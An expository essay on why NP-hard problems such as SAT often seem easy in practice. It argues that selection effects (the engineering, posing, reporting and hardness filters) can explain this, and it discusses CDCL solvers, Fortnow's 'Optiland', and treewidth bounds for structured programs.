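# Selection effects behind the impression that real-world problems are easy

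## Why problems that are hard in theory often look easy in practice

Computer scientists class many everyday problems in scheduling, routing and circuit checking as intractable. No known method solves every case in reasonable time, and most researchers believe no such method exists. Yet companies run software that solves cases of these problems every day, some of them enormous. One explanation is that most cases that arise in practice are easy. A rival explanation is that selection effects give people a filtered sample, because they tend to pose questions they expect to answer, build things so that they can check them, and talk about what worked. If the second explanation is right, the software's successes are weaker evidence that real-world problems are easy than they seem to be.

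### Problems, instances and SAT

In complexity theory, a *problem* is a general question, and an *instance* is one particular case of it. Suppose the head of Meta asks an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives this example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. The problem is whether a given network contains a group of a given size in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Facebook's network together with the number 300 is an instance. The employee could try every group of 300, but there are far too many, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. However, a computer can check a proposed group in a moment, because 300 people form only 44,850 pairs.

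NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick algorithm for it would yield a quick algorithm for everything in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Finding the 300 friends is NP-complete, as are colouring a map with three colours, finding a salesman's tour below a given length, and tens of thousands of other problems. Each translates into all the rest, so either all of them have quick algorithms or none does. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

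The first problem that anyone proved NP-complete was propositional satisfiability, or SAT, as Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, recount. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Take a dinner party with three possible guests, Ann, Ben and Cleo. Ann or Ben must come. If Ann comes, so must Cleo, and if Ben comes, so must Cleo. But Ann and Cleo cannot both come. Writing A, B and C for "Ann comes" and so on, the formula is

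(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or C) and (not A or not C).

Each bracket is a *clause*, and a guest list has to satisfy all four. Only one of the eight possible lists works, the one where Ben and Cleo come and Ann stays at home. Adding a fifth clause, (not B or not C), rules out that list too, so none works. With three guests, the lists can be checked by hand, but each further variable doubles the number of possibilities, so a formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ assignments.

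NP-hardness is a claim about all instances of a problem taken together. If P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, then no algorithm can quickly test *every* logical formula for satisfiability, but one could still be quick on all but one in a billion formulas of each length. We also can't infer from NP-hardness whether the hard formulas arise in practical work such as airline planning. In the discussion under his blog post *SAT Solvers* (2009), the computer scientist Richard Lipton gave what he called a silly example. Someone keeps handing you networks and asks you to colour the points with four colours so that no two linked points match. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard in general, yet you succeed every time. The reason might be that every network you received was planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and planar networks always have a four-colouring.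 If you lacked the concept of planarity, you would be unable to explain your success.

### How a modern solver works

Most of today's SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). The solver picks a variable and guesses a value, for example that Ann comes. It then works out what the guess forces. Here, the second clause requires Cleo to come and the fourth forbids it. An older backtracking solver would undo the guess and try the opposite. A CDCL solver first identifies which guesses led to the contradiction and records this as a new clause, here simply (not A). This doesn't help with three guests, but in a large formula the solver may have made thousands of guesses, of which only four caused the contradiction. As long as it keeps the new clause, it will not repeat that combination anywhere in the search. The solver also uses the conflicts to help choose the next variable. From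 time to time it drops its current guesses and starts again with the clauses it has learned. It stops when every variable has a value and no clause is violated, or when it reaches a contradiction without having guessed anything, which proves that no solution exists.

CDCL solvers can settle formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables "almost routinely", including formulas of industrial interest, according to the logician Sam Buss (Buss (2018), in *The (Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness of Theory for Satisfiability Solvers*). For a million variables, the number of possible assignments has 301,030 digits, so the solver cannot be trying them one by one. Buss added that there was no good understanding of why CDCL is so effective, and researchers are still looking for one. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) proposes a new measure of a formula's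 structure to account for how CDCL behaves on industrial formulas.

CDCL is slow on some formulas, such as the one stating that $n+1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes with no two sharing. This is obviously impossible, but the solver's basic reasoning steps belong to a system called resolution, and in 1985 Armin Haken proved that any resolution proof of this impossibility has a length exponential in $n$. A solver confined to resolution must therefore take exponential time on these formulas, whether or not P equals NP.

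Better worst-case algorithms don't explain the successes either, although theorists now have one. Until October 2026, many theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three literals per clause, needs time that is truly exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI announced another refutation at almost the same time. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the SAT researcher Stefan Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the better of its algorithm's two versions is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. In Computational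 Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL in practice.

### Clarke's claim and Fortnow's Optiland

Some respected researchers have said that real problems are easy. In 2009, Lipton reported from a workshop on design automation and theory that Edmund Clarke and others had said, in effect, that their solvers easily handle all the SAT instances that arise naturally. Clarke had won the Turing Award and spent about three decades on methods for verifying hardware. Lipton found it strange that theorists were sure SAT is hard while solver builders were sure it is easy, but he could think of many ways for both to be right.

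Paul Beame, a theorist who helped Lipton with the post, advised treating the claim with caution. Before they turned to SAT, people in verification had been working on problems that are hard for PSPACE, a class at least as hard as NP and probably much harder, so SAT seemed easy by comparison. Solvers also do fail, for reasons that nobody could predict. In Clarke's field, a SAT instance arises "naturally" when an engineer has designed a circuit and someone has written down a question about it, so the word means "in the ordinary course of work". Lipton also passed on the claim without saying how many instances people had tried or how many they had dropped.

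Fortnow's version is broader. In Computational Complexity's *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2021), he described computing as heading for "Optiland", a seemingly impossible place in which we can solve many of the toughest NP-complete problems in practice and cryptography nonetheless survives. It seems impossible because, if P equalled NP and the algorithm were practical, people could optimise nearly everything, but an eavesdropper could also break nearly every code. In Optiland, people get most of the benefit of such an algorithm while their codes stay secure.

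Fortnow has since grown more confident of the first half. A cartoon in Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook shows an employee telling his boss that he can't find an efficient algorithm, but neither can a long line of famous people. The moral was that you could stop once you had shown a problem to be NP-complete. Fortnow argues in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, that this is now the point at which you start trying other approaches, because good tools often solve or closely approximate practical instances. By November 2026 he was asking what, apart from breaking codes, anyone could do with P = NP that they couldn't already do by other means.

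The claim that cryptography has held up now needs qualifying, though much of it still stands. In June 2026, Fortnow still called our codes unbreakable in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

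Both halves of Optiland concern the same problem, because one can write the task of breaking a code as a SAT formula and give it to the solver that checks circuits. A reader of Fortnow's 2021 post pointed to such a formula, published by a SAT specialist, with fewer than 10,000 variables. Solving it amounts to breaking the widely used cipher AES with a 128-bit key. The same reader noted that most formulas in the annual solver competition have millions of variables. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Another reader said that factoring is no harder than SAT in practice, and that the instances people care about happen to be easy for SAT and hard for factoring.

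### Why "easy on average" is the wrong description

Russell Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) described five worlds, any of which could be ours as far as anyone could prove. They include "Algorithmica", where P equals NP or nearly so, and "Heuristica", where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, as SAT can seem to be. In "Pessiland", the name Fortnow was playing on, NP problems are hard on average and yet cryptography is impossible. "Cryptomania" is at the far end from Algorithmica, and there strangers can exchange secrets over a public line.

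Optiland can't be both Heuristica and Cryptomania, though it sounds like both, as Fortnow explained on Computational Complexity in 2024. An average depends on a rule for drawing instances at random, and in Heuristica NP problems are easy on average under any such rule that a computer can carry out quickly. To make a key for the RSA cipher, a computer draws two large prime numbers at random and multiplies them. The product is public, and anyone who recovers the two primes can read the messages. This procedure is a quick rule for drawing instances of factoring, which is an NP problem. In Heuristica those instances would be easy on average, so an eavesdropper could usually break the cipher. The same is true of other schemes, because every one of them needs a quick way to make its keys. So if cryptography works, some NP problems are hard on average and the world is not Heuristica.

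Fortnow concluded that Impagliazzo's list of worlds does not include one in which people solve many NP problems in practice even though those problems are not easy on average. He wondered about adding such a world and calling it "Practica". Researchers who work on solvers had suggested to him that the hard problems are the ones someone designed to be hard. He said he did not know how to express that mathematically, or even what the right questions were.

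A reader commenting on Lipton's post fifteen years earlier asked what probability measure people have in mind when they say that "most" SAT instances are easy, which may be one of the right questions. For random formulas or random keys, a theorist can write the measure down. But the instances that reach a solver in practice depend on people's decisions about what to build, what to ask and how to phrase it, and nobody has written down the measure for those instances.

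### The world or the sample

People often remark that old houses are better built than new ones, but shoddy houses are less likely to survive long enough to be seen. Suppose that the builders of a town put up 100 houses in 1850, of which 20 were sound and 80 shoddy. Today 18 of the sound houses and 8 of the shoddy ones are still standing. A visitor finds that about seven in ten of the old houses are solid and concludes that builders in 1850 built well, although only 20 of the original 100 were sound. This is a *selection effect*, a difference between the cases someone observes and all the cases there are, which arises because the chance of observing a case depends on the property under study.

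Clarke's position is close to the visitor's, with ease in place of soundness. A formula reaches a solver only after somebody has thought the question worth posing and found a way to encode it, and perhaps, as one of Lipton's correspondents suggested, after a designer has reworked the circuit until the solver could handle it. If easy instances are more likely to survive these steps, people who use the solver will find nearly every problem easy, whatever the original mix. They would find the same if the original mix had been easy too. The solver's record looks the same in both cases, and the difference shows only when the solver is run on problems that nobody selected for it.

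## How selection could produce the impression

### Simon's reversal

Both explanations appear in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), an essay much older than modern SAT solvers. Herbert Simon, a professor of administration and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked how scientists manage to understand systems with many interacting parts, such as cells, firms and economies. He observed that in most of these systems the parts form groups and interact much more strongly within a group than across groups. He called such systems *nearly decomposable*. His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, while the whole building takes days. One thermometer in each room is therefore enough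 to predict the temperatures over the next few days.

Working on one part at a time can also make a hopeless search easy. A burglar who blindly tries combinations on a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings, needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if a defect makes each dial click at the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one after another in about 500 attempts.

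Simon wrote that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, even though very few conceivable systems have this structure. He first treated their prevalence as the reason people can understand so much of the world. He then considered that there might be important systems without this structure, in which case "they may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". Perhaps the world looks orderly because people overlook the parts that aren't.

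Simon did not settle whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it only appears hierarchical because we miss the parts that are not. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, and he illustrated why with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts and has to put his work down when the phone rings. When Tempus puts his down, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora assembles stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on. Simon estimated that if there is a one in a hundred chance of a call while either man is adding a part, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long to finish a watch. Evolution is interrupted too, so among the complex forms that could exist, those with stable sub-units are the ones that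 have had time to evolve.

He had therefore described two kinds of selection. If unstable forms never get finished, the systems that exist really are more tractable than they would otherwise be. People may also overlook the systems they can't take apart, which would make the world seem more tractable than it is.

*Simon on complexity*, a 2013 post on the philosopher Daniel Little's blog Understanding Society, objects that Simon's view predates chaos theory, in which small initial differences can lead to very different outcomes. Little doubts that nearly decomposable systems commonly produce social processes. Whether a city rose up in the Arab Spring of 2011 may have depended on a broken phone chain or the defection of one leader. This counts against Simon's belief that decomposable systems are the norm, but less against his reversal. People observed the uprisings, though they may well have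 failed to predict them. A list of successfully modelled social processes would probably leave them out.

### Things built so that people can check them

Lipton's *SAT Solvers* lists possible reasons for the solvers' success. Most concern the formulas as given, which might resemble random ones, for example, or have small *treewidth*, a measure of how close a network is to a tree. But the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian suggested to Lipton that a hardware designer at Intel might run a solver on her design, find that it can't finish, and keep changing the design until it can. Lipton likened this to natural selection and wondered whether every practical design is close to one that a solver can check efficiently. If so, the designer never has to change much, and the solver will have an excellent record on finished designs however many drafts it failed to check.

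A designer can also prevent the failure. One of Lipton's readers gave an example from chip layout, where engineers first place the components and then route the wires between them. Finding the shortest wiring is NP-complete, so the engineers write the placement program partly to make routing easier.

Some artifacts may be easy to check even though nobody made them with a solver in mind. Another reader pointed out that a programmer usually has a simple reason for believing that a program works. People are bad at keeping track of a hundred things, so the reason probably splits into a small number of cases. The formula would then contain a few important variables, and everything else would follow easily once the solver had fixed their values.

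These are all forms of the *engineering filter*, people's tendency to build and revise artifacts so that they can answer questions about them. In *Is computational hardness the rule or the exception?*, Boaz Barak (2015) considered how far this filter might extend. As a cryptographer, Barak was used to presuming a problem hard until shown otherwise, and he noted that counting arguments support this presumption by suggesting that a generic problem is hard. People who check hardware and software have the opposite experience, but the systems they check were designed by people to be correct, and a person could perhaps have verified them by hand with a lot of effort.

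Barak's other example is economic equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing course. Finding one is computationally hard in general, but economists like to reply that there is milk on the shelves, so producers and consumers must have found one. Barak suggested that society may have chosen rules that make the task manageable, such as a fixed price for milk instead of complicated contracts. A reader objected that the price of milk does change, so "simple" would be a better word than "fixed". The reader added that milk is an especially favourable case because, unlike houses, people buy it often and in small, identical units.

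Natural selection may have filtered proteins in a similar way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has argued that AI's success at predicting how proteins fold was foreseeable, because evolution has repeatedly found proteins that fold reliably, so the problem must have a benign structure that a learning system could pick up. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that living things contain only the sequences that survived billions of years of selection. Evolution found "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean", and the prediction program AlphaFold learned the island. The post goes too far when it adds that any program specialised to these proteins must fail on other sequences. Folding is NP-hard in the standard simplified models, but NP-hardness concerns only the worst case and doesn't establish how many of the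 other sequences are hard to predict. The two sides hardly disagree about the proteins that biologists study.

The other filters change only which problems people see, while the engineering filter also changes the problems themselves. When the Intel designer has finished revising her chip, it really is easy to check, and it would be just as easy for a stranger who picked it at random. It would be wrong to infer that chips are easy to check even when nobody has revised them, or that a capable person or AI agent will find a problem equally easy when nobody has prepared it.

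Beame's comment on Lipton's post is consistent with this explanation. He observed that correct designs tend to be easy to verify and that buggy ones cause the real difficulty, so trouble verifying a system is itself a reason to suspect a bug. Even if the designer had a simple idea, the buggy system no longer follows it. He also saw a limit to the filtering, since somebody has to find and fix those bugs and engineers can't simply give up on the hard cases.

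Cryptographers, by contrast, design their instances so that nobody can solve them, and Barak conceded that his own field might be the outlier for that reason. Neither cryptographers nor chip designers encounter a fair sample of problems.

### Questions chosen because someone can answer them

The *posing filter* is people's tendency to formulate, simplify or take up the problems they expect to solve. *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023), a post by the mathematician and programmer Jeremy Kun in the newsletter Halfspace, describes a clear case. At Google, Kun used solvers for integer linear programming, which look for the best way to satisfy a set of linear constraints when the quantities have to be whole numbers. He and his colleagues hoped to plan Google's data centres with a single model covering everything from individual memory sticks to worldwide power use. The best solvers could not handle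 it in a reasonable time, which for Kun meant about twelve hours, so the team broke the model into subproblems that the solvers could finish. This made some plans worse, because a large early decision sometimes ruled out a better choice later.

A log of the completed runs would show a series of successes but not the question Google originally wanted to answer. The trouble with that question was partly numerical, because the costs differed by so many orders of magnitude that rounding errors sent the solver to the wrong parts of the search. But Kun also blamed NP-hardness. Users normally tell an integer programming solver to stop once it has proved that its solution is within a certain margin of the best one. The exponential growth comes from working out the last 0.01 per cent, so the choice of margin affects how hard the problem is to solve.

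People also do this without solvers. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* describes people as better than machines at avoiding formally hard problems, and as willing to switch to a different problem halfway through. The essay also points to tasks that never reach a solver. For example, writing a great symphony is difficult to state as a formal problem, so nobody counts it as a failure of SAT solvers.

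The tasks that do reach a solver may not have needed one. Robert Harper, who works on programming languages, commented under Lipton's post that people can translate verification problems into SAT but don't have to. With more ingenuity, they might have found a quick algorithm for the original task. For example, each clause in the formula about Ann, Ben and Cleo mentions only two guests, and there is a quick algorithm for all formulas of that kind, however long the guest list. A CDCL solver that solved one with a million guests would look impressive, but a much simpler program could have done the same. Harper's suggestion makes the solvers' record less informative about NP-hard problems, but it also implies that some practical tasks were easy all along.

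Barak wrote that in most of machine learning, researchers try to do things that humans already succeed at, such as understanding images and language. They therefore knew before they started that something the size of a brain could do the task.

Useful problems might also just happen to be easy. A reader who signed as Sanjeev suggested to Barak that some problems become hard precisely where the answer is of little use. In dictionary learning, for instance, an algorithm looks for a set of building blocks that it can combine to form the data, and a set beyond a certain size may make no sense. People who cared only about usefulness would then pose mostly easy problems. Barak found the idea very interesting but called it "a big if".

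The strength of the posing filter depends on how well people can predict difficulty. Beame says nobody understands what makes a SAT solver fail. If so, engineers cannot weed out individual hard formulas beforehand, but they can still avoid whole families of problems, such as breaking ciphers, and stay below sizes that caused trouble before.

### Failures that go unreported

Kun wrote his post because people kept remarking online that NP-hard problems like SAT and the travelling salesman problem are "basically solved". He replied that everyone who uses the solvers is acutely aware of the difficulty. The *reporting filter*, the tendency to publish and remember successes more than failures, would produce this disagreement. Readers of papers hear about the runs that worked, while users also encounter the ones that never finish.

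Kun's account of wildlife conservation shows how a failed attempt can go uncounted. Lily Xu and her colleagues wanted to schedule ranger patrols to deter poachers, and they first tried a method that relied on integer programming. The solvers could not handle problems of the size they needed. The researchers found a way to split the task up, and did a lot of extra work to show that the result was still optimal. Kun supposed that without this extra work, it would have been hard to publish. Someone who counts published solutions will correctly count this as a success, but will not count the failed first attempt.

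Some failures become public, usually because they affect many people. The developers of Conda, a program that installs software packages and works out which versions are compatible, published an article on its performance problems. Kun summarized the cause as slow SAT solvers.

### The arithmetic of a filtered record

The effect of posing and reporting on a record is easy to calculate. Call a problem easy if a stated solver settles it within a stated time, and hard otherwise. Let "recorded" mean that someone posed the problem and that the result reached the observer. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a recorded problem is easy and the probability that it is hard. Dividing one by the other gives

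$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{recorded})}{P(\text{hard}\mid\text{recorded})}=\frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}\times\frac{P(\text{recorded}\mid\text{easy})}{P(\text{recorded}\mid\text{hard})}.$$

The ratio of easy to hard problems in the record equals the true ratio multiplied by the recording rate for easy problems divided by the rate for hard ones. If 200 of 1,000 problems are easy, and easy problems enter the record at a rate of 0.9 and hard ones at a rate of 0.02, the record will contain 180 easy problems and 16 hard ones. About 92% of the recorded problems are easy, although 80% of all 1,000 are hard.

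Two moderate filters in a row are enough to produce a rate as low as 0.02. Suppose people pose 90% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, then report every easy problem they posed but only a fifth of the hard ones. An easy problem is then 9 times as likely as a hard one to be posed and, once posed, 5 times as likely to be reported. Overall, it is 45 times as likely to be reported, which is the ratio of 0.9 to 0.02.

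Working backwards from a record that is 92% easy, the true share of easy problems could be almost anything:

| Easy problems are recorded more often by a factor of | True share of easy problems |
|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 92% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 45 | 20% |
| 100 | 10% |

Someone who knew the factor could still read the true share off the table. With a factor of 45, a world in which 80% of problems are easy would produce a record that is more than 99% easy, so a record of 92% would be evidence against such a world. But nobody knows the factor. Estimating it would require counting the hard problems that people never posed or never reported, which leave the least evidence.

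Engineering changes a different term in the formula, the true odds. Suppose that designers rework half of the 800 hard problems until they are easy. There are now 600 easy problems and 400 hard ones, so the true share of easy problems has risen from 20% to 60%. The same two filters then yield a record that is over 98% easy. More than half of the gap between the original 20% and the recorded 98% is real improvement in this example, so selective reporting explains only part of it.

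### When the easy cases drop out

People who work on open problems often get the opposite impression, that nearly everything of interest is NP-hard. Selection can also explain this. After decades of computing, programmers have settled most of the problems that had quick algorithms, and hardly anyone still thinks of them as problems. Sorting names and finding the shortest route between two towns matter as much as ever, but neither would appear on a list of open challenges. This is the *hardness filter*, in which people drop easy cases because they are no longer interesting, so the ones that remain are hard.

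The same formula applies when selection favors hard cases. A library of test problems might keep 10% of the easy cases it receives and 80% of the hard ones. From the 1,000 problems of which 200 are easy, it would keep 20 easy cases and 640 hard ones, so only about 3% of the library would be easy. Even if 800 of the 1,000 were easy, the library would hold 80 easy cases and 160 hard ones, and a researcher who knew only the library would conclude that two-thirds of problems are hard when only a fifth are.

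The two kinds of filter can act on the same collection. The last commenter under Barak's post saw "a big selection effect" in the question itself, because researchers look at problems near the current frontier of hardness and skip those that are much too easy or much too hard. The resulting sample can mislead them in either direction, depending on whether it leaves out more easy problems or more hard ones.

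The commenter explained the price of milk similarly. The price is probably not the exact equilibrium, but hiring a consultant to improve it would cost more than the improvement was worth, so nobody poses the exact problem. The milk on the shelves is evidence that an approximate answer is good enough for the shops, but not that the exact problem is easy.

### A parallel dispute about small exponents

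Theorists have had much the same argument about problems that are classed as easy because they have *polynomial-time* algorithms. The number of steps such an algorithm takes is bounded by a fixed power of the input size $n$, but the exponent can be enormous. An algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps qualifies and is useless. The time hierarchy theorem implies that, for every exponent, some problems solvable in polynomial time need an exponent at least that large. Yet the theorist Avi Wigderson has observed that very few of the known polynomial-time algorithms for natural problems have exponents above 3 or 4, though the first algorithm found for a problem may have had an exponent of 30 or 40.

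Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, trace the history of three problems. The first is linear programming, which means maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Its first polynomial algorithm, Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, took time proportional to $n^4$, leaving aside a factor for the number of digits in the data. Later methods lowered the exponent to 3.5, then 3, then 2.5, and now about 2.38. For factoring polynomials with integer coefficients, the exponent fell from 8 to 6 and then to about 3. Algorithms also became faster for the third problem, pairing off as many points of a network as possible using only its links, although nobody has improved on the best one for four decades. Ladha and colleagues conclude that people refine a method far more easily than they discover it. They call the pattern empirical and "a social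 phenomenon".

One explanation for the small exponents is selection. An algorithm with exponent 3 is already slow on large inputs, so people may not bother to develop or discuss anything much slower. Another explanation is how people describe problems. Finding 300 mutual friends among $n$ Facebook users by trying every group of 300 takes roughly $n^{300}$ steps, which is polynomial because the group size is fixed. But people treat the group size as part of the input and call the method exponential, so this natural example of a huge exponent isn't counted among polynomial-time algorithms.

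The main objection to the selection account is that people work on exponential algorithms all the time. If slowness kept algorithms out of the literature, it should have excluded exponential ones first. On the rival account, exponents are small because people find a fast algorithm only when a problem has some structure that suggests one, and this structure tends to allow a low exponent.

Wigderson's observation supports the objection. If theorists know of early algorithms with exponents of 30 or 40, somebody published them, presumably because any polynomial algorithm for the problem was news. A filter that removed slow algorithms would have removed these. Selection may still affect which problems receive later improvements, since researchers have more reason to speed up linear programming than something nobody uses. The three histories can't settle this, because Ladha and colleagues chose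 them to illustrate the pattern. A fairer test would list every natural problem when it gained its first polynomial algorithm, then count how many of the exponents came down.

### What each filter predicts

A similar test is possible for solvers, because the filters would produce different results. If the posing filter is strong, solvers should do noticeably worse on problems that no user of a solver chose, such as those where a law fixes the question and nobody may simplify it. People should also pose larger problems as solvers improve. If a team like Kun's had a solver ten times as powerful, it would merge some of its subproblems into larger ones, and its success rate would stay about the same.

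If a company logged every run, including the ones its engineers stopped after a night of waiting, the reporting filter should make the success rate in published papers much higher than the rate in those logs. If the two rates are about the same, the filter can't explain much of the impression that real-world problems are easy.

If the engineering filter is at work, finished artifacts should be easier to check than their early drafts and than similar artifacts whose makers never used a checker. They should still be easy to check when a stranger chooses which ones to examine. The ease should also come from the artifact's structure, so a formula of the same size without that structure should take much longer to check.

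If the hardness filter operates, collections of open problems and old test cases will be harder than the problems people usually bring to a solver. A poor score on such a collection would then be weak evidence of how well the solver handles the problems it usually gets.

If the filters are weak and most problems are easy, solvers should do about equally well in all these places. This view is hardest to distinguish from the engineering filter, since on both views a finished chip picked at random will be easy to check. The two views differ about things that nobody built. Barak proposed leaving the matter to physicists, whose problems come from nature, which presumably isn't biased towards hard or easy problems. He then wondered whether it might be, since natural processes are also computations, at least when they run forwards. One of his readers thought that it is, and that many natural processes,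 including economic and social ones, amount to rather easy computations.

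## What theorems say about problems people design

A filtered record is misleading because nobody can see what the filters removed. A theorem about every artifact of a certain kind avoids this problem because it also covers those that nobody published or tried to check. Computer scientists have proved such theorems for a few of the things people design. Most of these theorems rely on some limit to how interconnected the parts of those things can be.

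### Treewidth

Suppose you want to know whether four colours are enough to colour a network of 1,000 nodes so that no two linked nodes have the same colour. There are $4^{1000}$ ways to colour the nodes, a number with 603 digits. If the network is a chain, you can colour it from one end to the other, remembering only the colour of the previous node. *Treewidth* measures how much you have to remember when the network is more tangled than a chain.

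Treewidth is defined by covering the network with overlapping groups of nodes, or *bags*, and arranging the bags in a tree. Every node must be in some bag, every two linked nodes must share a bag, and the bags containing a given node must form a connected part of the tree. The width is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement. A chain has treewidth 1, like any other tree, and a ring has treewidth 2. Fortnow's 300 mutual friends have treewidth 299, because some bag must contain all of them.

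You can now test whether four colours are enough by working through the bags one at a time, starting at the tips of the tree. For each bag, you list the colourings of its nodes that give linked nodes different colours. Moving inwards, you keep a colouring of the next bag only if it agrees, on the nodes they share, with some colouring you kept for each bag behind it. You can forget any node that doesn't appear further in, because you have already checked all its links. If you keep any colouring of the last bag, four colours are enough. A bag of $w+1$ nodes has at most $4^{w+1}$ colourings, so the test takes on the order of $1{,}000 \times 4^{w+1}$ steps for a network of treewidth $w$.

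| Treewidth | Steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 16 microseconds |
| 6 | 16 million | 16 milliseconds |
| 10 | 4 billion | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 4 million billion | 51 days |
| 30 | 5 thousand billion billion | about 146,000 years |

The running time still grows exponentially, but with the treewidth rather than the number of nodes. A network with a million nodes and treewidth 6 would take only about 16 seconds. Similar methods work for most NP-hard questions about networks.

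However, someone has to find the bags first, and computing the treewidth of a network is itself NP-complete. Bodlaender, Bonnet and colleagues (2025) proved in *Treewidth is NP-Complete on Cubic Graphs* that this remains true even if every node has exactly three links. So it helps a great deal if the network comes with a good arrangement of bags, as computer programs nearly do.

### Programs without goto

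A program's *control-flow graph* has a node for each statement and a link wherever one statement can follow another. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, have to solve many hard problems on such graphs, including register allocation. A processor has a few registers, which are much faster than its main memory, and two variables can share a register unless the program needs both values at the same moment. Fitting the variables into as few registers as possible is a colouring problem, with the registers as colours. For networks in general, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to come within any constant factor of the minimum unless P = NP.

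In *All Structured Programs Have Small Tree Width and Good Register Allocation* (1998), Mikkel Thorup showed that compilers face a much easier problem than this. For programs without *goto*, a command that jumps to an arbitrary place in the program, he proved that the control-flow graph has treewidth at most 3 in Algol and Pascal, 5 in Modula-2 and 6 in C. Other researchers later found that some of these C programs reach 7. *Series-Parallel-Loop Decompositions of Control-flow Graphs* (Cai, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) now gives 7 as the bound for structured programs.

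The bounds differ because the languages offer different ways of leaving a block of code early. Gustedt, Mæhle and Telle explain in *The Treewidth of Java Programs* that a program made only of simple loops and if-statements has treewidth 2, and that each further kind of jump adds at most one, however often the programmer uses it. For example, C's *continue* jumps back to the start of the current loop. Even if a loop contains fifty *continue* commands, they all jump to the same statement, so adding that statement to every bag for the loop's body accounts for all of them. A nested loop's *continue* commands go to its own start, so the inner bags need the inner destination instead of the outer one, and the width doesn't build up as the loops nest.

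This argument also shows how a compiler can build the bags while it reads the program's text, although Thorup's original method makes them much wider than necessary on some programs. Using these bags, Thorup could find an allocation that uses at most four times the minimum number of registers, in time proportional to the length of the program. Bodlaender, Gustedt and Telle, in *Linear-time register allocation for a fixed number of registers*, then gave an equally fast exact test of whether a goto-free program fits into a given number of registers. According to *On the Tree Width of Ada Programs*, a standard way of finding a program's longest possible running time also takes linear time when treewidth is bounded.

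Java has no goto, but it lets programmers label a loop and jump to its start or end from any loop inside it. This breaks the argument above, since an inner loop can contain jumps to the start and end of every loop around it. Gustedt and colleagues proved that with $k$ labels one can write a Java method, a self-contained piece of a program, whose treewidth is at least $2k+1$. Their example with three labels has eight parts, each linked directly to all the others. Because $k$ can be arbitrarily large, the treewidth of Java programs has no upper limit.

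Java programmers rarely use labelled jumps. Gustedt and colleagues found them in about 0.13% of 9,387 methods from Java's standard library. Ignoring the labels, their upper bound on treewidth averaged 2.7 across the library, and only one method reached 5. The average was 2.6 across 3,135 methods from seven application programs. C without goto guarantees small treewidth, but Java does not, so the small treewidth of Java programs comes from programmers' habits.

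Edsger Dijkstra argued against goto in 1968 because programs full of jumps were hard for people to follow, and programmers adopted the rule to make code easier to read. The rule also happened to bound the treewidth of programs' control-flow graphs. This resembles the engineering filter, except that nobody had to revise a program because a register allocator had failed on it. The posing and reporting filters can't explain the result, because Thorup's theorem also applies to programs that people abandoned or never showed to anyone.

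Still, a bound of 7 is not enough to make a compiler fast, because the running time of the exact methods also grows steeply with the number of registers. Before the work of Cai and colleagues, the exact algorithms could handle only 8 registers, while standard processors such as the x86 family have 16. Cai and colleagues replaced treewidth with a description that fits control-flow graphs exactly, building each graph by the same steps as the program's grammar. For every function in a test suite for small embedded devices, their algorithm either found the minimum number of registers or showed that it was above 20. The treewidth method failed on 554 of the functions. The functions were short, with about 16 statements on average. An exact method that covers ordinary processors came 28 years after Thorup's theorem.

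The theorem also concerns only questions whose difficulty lies in the control-flow graph. *SAT Solvers* mentions a program that goes through all triples of natural numbers until it finds one for which a given polynomial equals zero. The program is a single loop with no goto, so its treewidth is tiny and it is easy to compile. But if the polynomial may have more variables, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a program ever stops. Lipton credits Stephen Cook with the insight that the difficulty comes from the natural numbers and not from the program.

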